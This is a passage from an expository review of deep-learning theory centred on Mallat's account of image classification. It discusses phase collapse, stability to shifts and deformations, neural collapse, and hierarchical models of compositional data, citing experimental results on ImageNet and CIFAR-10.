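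The network alternates between two ways of raising the ratio. The first moves the class averages apart. Suppose a filter responds to one class with 1 or −1, equally often, and to another class with 5 or −5, equally often. Both classes average zero, so a linear classifier cannot use this response. Taking absolute values moves the averages to 1 and 5. Rectifiers have the same effect when filters come in pairs of opposite sign, and they lose no information, because max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0) = u. Zarka and colleagues proved that applying rectifiers to such pairs can never lower the Fisher ratio.

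The other way is to pull each class closer to its own average. Soft-thresholding moves every number towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With a threshold of 2, it turns 7 into 5 and −1 into 0. If the small responses are mostly clutter, such as an irrelevant background, this reduces the spread within a class while moving its average only a little.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 error | Fisher ratio | CIFAR-10 error | Fisher ratio |
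|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed scattering | 73.0% | 2.0 | 27.7% | 12 |
| With learned projections | 42.3% | 18 | 12.8% | 20 |
| With projections and soft-thresholding | 31.4% | 51 | 8.0% | 43 |
| With projections and thresholded rectifiers | 29.7% | 44 | 7.6% | 41 |
| ResNet (18 layers for ImageNet, 20 for CIFAR-10) | 30.2% | not given | 8.8% | not given |

Fixed scattering works well on digits but misclassifies most ImageNet pictures. Replacing its preset rule for reducing the number of channels with learned projections cuts the ImageNet error from 73.0% to 42.3%. This fits Mallat's idea that a network should first linearize variations and then learn which directions to drop. Concentrating the classes lowers the error further to 29.7%, slightly below ResNet-18's. A network can therefore reach this accuracy without learning any spatial filters.

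The Fisher ratio is only a rough guide to accuracy. On both collections, soft-thresholding gives a higher ratio than the thresholded rectifier but also more errors. In the best CIFAR-10 network, the ratio rises from 1.8 at the input to 40 after eight layers, with a dip from 13 to 11 at the third, where a projection reduces the number of channels. The ratio describes averages over whole classes, while Mallat's margin applies to every pair of pictures with different answers. Two classes can have well-separated averages even if a few pictures in one are nearly identical to pictures in the other.

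### Phase or sparsity

The success of thresholding seemed to confirm that sparsity is central, but a thresholded rectifier removes signs as well as small values. An earlier ImageNet result has the same ambiguity. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019) re-expressed scattering coefficients as combinations of a few learned patterns, so that only about 4% of the new numbers were non-zero. This raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 26.1% to 51.6%. But their method also forced every number to be non-negative, so the gain could have come from removing signs or from removing small values.

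Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, separated the two effects. The response of a complex-valued wavelet has an amplitude, which measures how strongly the pattern is present, and a phase, which depends on the pattern's exact position. A small shift of the picture changes the phase but hardly affects the amplitude. What they call phase collapse is taking the absolute value, which discards the phase and keeps the amplitude, whereas soft-thresholding keeps the phase and reduces the amplitude.

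Their network repeats x_{j+1} = |W P_j x_j|, where W applies fixed wavelets and P_j is a learned combination of channels, and it uses no thresholds. With eleven such steps, its top-1 error on ImageNet was 35.9%. The error fell to 30.1%, level with ResNet-18, when each layer also passed on a copy of the responses with their phases intact. Discarding every phase therefore loses useful information, presumably because the position of a feature sometimes helps to identify an object.

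On CIFAR-10, the version with copies had an error of 7.7%. Replacing the absolute value with soft-thresholding, using learned thresholds, raised the error to 22.5%. Three other operations that keep the phase did somewhat better, with a lowest error of 17.0%. Without the copies, soft-thresholding had an error of 36.7%, worse than scattering with no learned combinations.

Guth and colleagues also tried the swap in a ResNet-18 with learned spatial filters, which is closer to an ordinary network. They removed the learned constants that act as thresholds and varied the nonlinearity. The top-1 error on ImageNet was 32.6% with the usual rectifier, 35.3% with the absolute value and 50.0% with soft-thresholding. Discarding the sign therefore helps accuracy more than shrinking the amplitude, but the error with the absolute value is still five percentage points higher than that of the standard ResNet-18.

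They give a mathematical reason why thresholding alone isn't enough. If small shifts leave a class unchanged, all phases are equally likely, so the responses average zero for every class. They still average zero after soft-thresholding, so a linear classifier can't use these averages to tell the classes apart. Repeating the operation doesn't help much, because once a representation is sparse and its phases are random, no rotation of the axes can make it much sparser. Numerical estimates suggest that a rotation can reduce the sum of the amplitudes by at most about 11%.

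Guth and colleagues conclude that phase collapse is necessary and sufficient for separating classes linearly in complex image collections. Their experiments support sufficiency well, since their phase-collapse network reaches the accuracy of a ResNet-18. The case for necessity is narrower, because they tested only a handful of alternative operations and their theory covers simplified classes.

The result strengthens Mallat's 2016 argument that a network must remove phase or sign before averaging, since this step now appears to account for most of the accuracy. It weakens his account of the constants in rectifiers as soft thresholds that increase sparsity, because the later networks reach the same accuracy without them.

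Guth and colleagues suggest that the learned combinations of channels make responses sparser for some classes than for others, so that the average amplitude of the responses can distinguish the classes. For the same total energy, sparser responses have a lower average amplitude. For example, the responses (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have equal energy, but their average amplitudes are 1 and 2. Mallat's 2016 proposal gave sparsity a different role, in which sparse responses on separate fibers protect pictures close to a class boundary. None of these experiments tracked such pictures through the layers, so they did not test that proposal.

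## Measurements on trained networks

Ordinary networks train without the constraints that Mallat's group built into theirs. If his account is right, they should still become stable to small deformations and shrink differences within a class while keeping the classes apart. Some of the first measurements seemed to refute this prediction.

### One-pixel shifts

A one-pixel shift of the whole picture, which no human would notice, should be the easiest deformation for a network to ignore. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six trained networks on such shifts of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. When they cropped a square from each picture and moved the crop by one pixel, the top-ranked class from a 50-layer ResNet changed for 14% of the pictures. When they shrank each picture, placed it on a black background and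 moved it by one pixel, the class changed for 29%. For another trained copy of the same architecture, from a different software library, the figures were 6% and 20%.

Azulay and Weiss trace much of the problem to subsampling. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its patch, and the layer then keeps only the even positions. The response survives if the eye is at an even position, but disappears if the picture then moves by one pixel. In one of the six networks the subsampling factors multiply to 60, so exact invariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600. Blurring each layer before subsampling helps only partly.

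The effect grows with depth. Classifiers that Azulay and Weiss trained on early layers changed their output for fewer than 5% of one-pixel shifts, and those trained on deeper layers did so more often. Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound on shifts would suggest the opposite, but their theorem requires contractive layers and treats images as continuous functions, so a feature can't fall between two grid points.

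Training on shifted copies of the pictures doesn't solve the problem either. Azulay and Weiss report that networks then become invariant only for pictures that closely resemble the training set. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that modern networks still handle small, realistic transformations poorly.

### Pooling and smooth filters

Many early convolutional networks alternated convolutions with pooling layers, which replace each small block of numbers with its average or maximum. Researchers long assumed that pooling made these networks stable to deformations, much as the averaging window does in the scattering transform. Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues tested this assumption on ImageNet pictures in *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (2018). They laid a 5 by 5 grid of control points over each picture, moved every point by up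 to ten pixels in each direction, and warped the picture smoothly to fit.

Before training, networks with pooling were more stable to deformation than networks without it. After training, both had almost the same pattern of stability from layer to layer. The networks with pooling had become more sensitive to deformation during training, so pooling had initially given them more stability than the task required.

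Training made the filters smoother, meaning that neighbouring weights became more alike, and a smooth filter does some of the blurring that pooling would do. Ruderman and colleagues also built artificial tasks in which each class consisted of warped copies of a single handwritten digit. Networks trained on more strongly warped digits learned smoother filters. This counts against the view that stability comes from the architecture, but it agrees with Mallat's proposal that training adapts the filters to the deformations a task allows.

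### Stability relative to noise

None of this shows whether stability makes a network more accurate. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets* (2021), Petrini, Favero and colleagues set out to measure that. They also note that earlier tests either cropped the image, which is not a deformation, or produced images unlike those in the training set.

Their deformations are random sums of waves. If u and v are the horizontal and vertical positions in the picture, each running from 0 to 1, the horizontal displacement is

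Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv),

and the vertical displacement has the same form. The coefficients C_ij are random numbers with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), so fine ripples are weaker than broad bends. The sum leaves out waves with i² + j² above a cutoff c². The displacement is zero at the edges, so the frame stays in place. T sets the overall strength. Petrini and colleagues kept it low enough that the picture does not fold over itself and high enough that a typical point near the centre moves by about one pixel.

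They then compared the effect of a deformation g with the effect of random noise η that changes the pixel values by the same total amount. If f(x) now stands for the output of the network, the relative stability is

R_f = median ‖f(g.x) − f(x)‖² / median ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

A lower R_f means greater stability. Because the distances are squared, an R_f of 0.04 means a deformation moves the output a fifth as far as noise does.

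Before training, R_f was close to 1 in every architecture and at every depth, so the untrained networks were about as sensitive to deformations as to any other disturbance. After training, R_f was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern architectures on four image datasets, including ImageNet. It fell steadily from the first layer to the last, as Mallat's layer-by-layer account would suggest. On CIFAR-10, R_f started to fall only once the training set had about 1,000 images. Training on randomly shifted copies made little difference.

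Simple networks did not gain relative stability. In a network with four fully connected layers, where every unit receives input from the whole layer below, R_f rose during training. In LeNet, an early convolutional network with five layers, R_f reached about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on CIFAR-10 and compared R_f with the error on test pictures. The correlation was 0.97, measured between the logarithms of the two quantities, and the results roughly followed

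error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

For R_f = 0.04 this gives an error of 4%, and for R_f = 0.01 it gives 2%. Plain stability, which compares the effect of a deformation with the typical difference between two test pictures instead of with noise, was a much weaker guide on CIFAR-10. On other collections the advantage of relative stability was usually smaller:

| Picture collection | Correlation of error with plain stability | Correlation of error with relative stability |
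|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Relative stability does better largely because accurate networks are more sensitive to noise. With more training pictures, sensitivity to noise always rose, while sensitivity to deformations sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Petrini and colleagues explain this by considering two training pictures of different classes, on opposite sides of a boundary. If a network's output doesn't change with deformations, it has to change steeply along the few remaining directions to separate the two pictures. This steepness carries over to other pictures near the boundary.

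These measurements fit poorly with Mallat's framework as he wrote it. His linearization condition sets an absolute limit on the effect of a deformation, and he wanted every layer to be contractive. The measurements support a weaker version, in which deformations affect a network less than other changes of the same size do. This is still close to his basic idea of shrinking only harmless differences.

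The correlation also does not show that relative stability causes accuracy. The 15 architectures come from a few families, and the newer ones differ from the older ones in many ways that could improve both quantities. When Petrini and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet and then adapted it to CIFAR-10, its accuracy and relative stability both improved. This result is consistent with stability causing accuracy, but also with the ImageNet training improving each separately.

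### Classes that shrink to points

The most striking evidence for contraction and separation comes from the end of training. Researchers often continue to train a network after it classifies every training picture correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured the last layer during this period on seven picture collections and three types of architecture. The representations of all training pictures in a class converge to their average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at the widest equal angles possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. In the end, the network picks the class whose average is nearest to the picture's representation.

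Neural collapse, as they named it, is an extreme form of what Mallat described, since the spread within each class disappears and the classes become as evenly separated as possible. Accuracy on test pictures also improved during the collapse. But the collapse was measured on training pictures, and a network could in principle produce the same pattern by memorizing them one at a time, without learning any symmetry. Mallat also wanted to explain why layers trained on one task are useful for another. A fully collapsed layer retains nothing about a training picture except its class, so the useful layers are probably earlier in the network.

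Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, studied those earlier layers and found that collapse generally increases with depth. The spread within classes fell mostly in the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between class averages kept widening to the end of the network. On CIFAR-100, however, training did not clearly reduce the spread. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the pattern may not extend to harder tasks.

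He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found a more regular pattern. They measured roughly the inverse of the Fisher ratio, so lower values mean better separation. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, each layer multiplied this value by about 0.82, halving it every three and a half layers. Convolutional networks showed a similar but slightly less regular pattern. Before training there was no such pattern, and the value could rise with depth.

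The finding that every layer contributes equally to separation is hard to square with the finding that early layers contribute most. *A spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* offers a way to reconcile them. It describes several regimes, which depend on how nonlinear the network is and how noisy its training is. In some regimes all layers contribute equally, and in others the early or the late ones contribute more. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that collapse also depends on the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights. Gradual separation is common in trained networks, but Mallat's framework does not predict how much each layer contributes.

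### Reducing and expanding dimension

Mallat returned to trained networks as a co-author of *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2023). Two copies of a network trained from different random weights end up with different weights, but if their layers are wide enough, their representations are nearly the same apart from a rotation. The rainbow model explains this by treating each unit's weights as a random draw from a distribution shaped by training. In the simplest version of the model, this distribution is Gaussian, so its covariance matrix describes it completely. The matrix measures how strongly the weights vary in each direction.

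These matrices emphasized only a few directions. In one network for CIFAR-10, about 30 of 128 directions were enough to preserve the accuracy. Each layer therefore projects its input onto a small number of directions, then uses many random combinations and a nonlinearity to expand the result back into a high-dimensional representation. In two ImageNet networks, one of them a slightly modified ResNet-18, the number of important directions grew from about 10 in the early layers to about 60 in the late ones.

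The projections match Mallat's idea that a network discards unneeded directions. But the number of dimensions does not fall steadily with depth, because each expansion undoes the reduction before it. Much of the choice of directions also does not depend on the labels. In a network for CIFAR-10, the directions in which a layer's input varied most worked nearly as well as the learned ones, especially in the earlier layers. In Mallat's 2016 account, by contrast, the choice depends mainly on which changes leave the answer the same.

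To test the model, Guth and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained CIFAR-10 network with random draws from the Gaussian distributions. Accuracy fell from 92% to 85%, or to 89% when they retrained the final classifier. Individual channels in this network seem to have mattered less than the directions they emphasized as a group, which suggests that it had few specialized channels of the kind Mallat's fibers were meant to explain. However, the network had fixed wavelet filters. On ImageNet, the Gaussian version was inadequate at the widths used in practice, so specialized channels may matter more on harder tasks.

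### Learning how parts combine

A rival account treats composition as more important than deformation. A dog has a head and legs, the head has eyes and a nose, and each of these consists of simpler shapes. The theorems on compositional functions do not establish how many examples a network needs to learn such structure. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied this question with artificial data they call the Random Hierarchy Model.

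The model generates an input from its class label. Each class has m equivalent descriptions, each a string of s high-level features. Every feature has m equivalent descriptions made of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels, so the input has d = s^L symbols. The descriptions are chosen at random, except that no two features share one. Equivalent descriptions are called synonyms, because swapping one for another does not change the class.

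With n_c classes, deep networks learned the task from about

n_c m^L

examples. For 8 classes, 8 synonyms, 3 levels and strings of 2, this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096 examples, out of about 17 million possible inputs. A fourth level doubles the length of the input and multiplies the number of examples by 8, while the number of possible inputs rises to about 280 trillion. The requirement grows as a power of d and not exponentially, so the networks escape the curse of dimensionality. Networks with a single hidden layer did not, and neither did deep networks trained so that their weights hardly moved.

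The networks succeed by finding the synonyms. Two descriptions of the same feature occur equally often with each class, so a network can group them once it has seen enough examples to distinguish these frequencies from chance. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated that this also takes about n_c m^L examples. In their experiments, the hidden layers stopped reacting to swapped synonyms at the same training-set size where the error fell. When they changed the rules so that no description was more common in one class than in another, even deep networks with the right structure failed.

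For CIFAR-10, they assume three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, which gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. That is comparable to what modern networks need, but the estimate depends heavily on these guesses. With four levels instead of three, the same formula gives about 6,000 to 500,000.

This account differs from Mallat's on what is necessary. Deep fully connected networks, which have no built-in translation symmetry, also learned the task, and changing a single symbol can change the class, so the data need not be stable to small changes. But exchanging synonyms is a symmetry in the broad sense, because it changes the input without changing the class. It may even model differences between chair styles better than deformation does, if curved and straight legs count as synonyms. The networks learn these exchanges level by level, much as Mallat proposed for his symmetry groups.

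For images, the two accounts can be combined. In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) added empty space to the model. Each meaningful feature has s_0 empty positions around it and can move among them without changing the class, much as a line drawing of a dog still shows a dog if its lines move slightly. A convolutional network then needs about (s_0 + 1)² n_c m^L examples, up to a constant. Without shared weights, (s_0 + 1)² becomes (s_0 + 1)^L, and the number of examples is also multiplied by another factor that grows with depth. For s_0 = 2 and five levels, (s_0 + 1)² is 9 and (s_0 + 1)^L is 243, so the shared weights that Mallat emphasized greatly reduce the number of examples needed in this model.

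In this model, networks become insensitive to small movements and to synonyms at the same training-set size. This suggests that accuracy and stability may be correlated on CIFAR-10 because both depend on learning the hierarchy. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise treats invariance to deformations and invariance to synonyms as two properties that let networks learn from fewer examples. So far, the evidence for the combined account comes mainly from artificial data.

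### Symmetries learned from data

Vision transformers are a further test because they have much less translation symmetry built in than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches, labels each with its position, and processes each one using information from all the others. If it handles shifts well, it must have learned most of that ability from the training pictures.

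Gruver and colleagues examined hundreds of trained networks in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022). A network is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way, and the Lie derivative measures how far a network departs from equivariance under very small transformations. Larger and more accurate networks tended to be more equivariant whatever their architecture, and trained transformers could be more equivariant than convolutional networks. Like Azulay and Weiss, Gruver and colleagues traced many of the failures to the loss of fine detail on a pixel grid. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) argues that convolutional networks can learn translation invariance through training, though their architecture does not guarantee it.

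These results show that networks can learn a symmetry that appears throughout the training pictures. Mallat's argument also requires a symmetry learned from some classes to carry over to others. Perin and Deny tested a version of this in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024). They trained networks on digits, showing some classes at every rotation and others at only some, then tested the networks on the missing rotations. Fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers all failed to transfer the symmetry from the complete classes to the incomplete ones.

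Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning symmetries that their architecture lacks. Their theory covers infinitely wide networks that behave like fixed kernels and so don't learn new features, but their experiments used ordinary networks. In the theory, a network can generalize to missing examples only if they are closer, by the network's measure of distance, to known examples of their own class than to those of other classes. Small deformations are more likely to meet this condition than large rotations. But a network that generalizes this way relies on nearby examples, which Mallat argued are not available in high dimensions.
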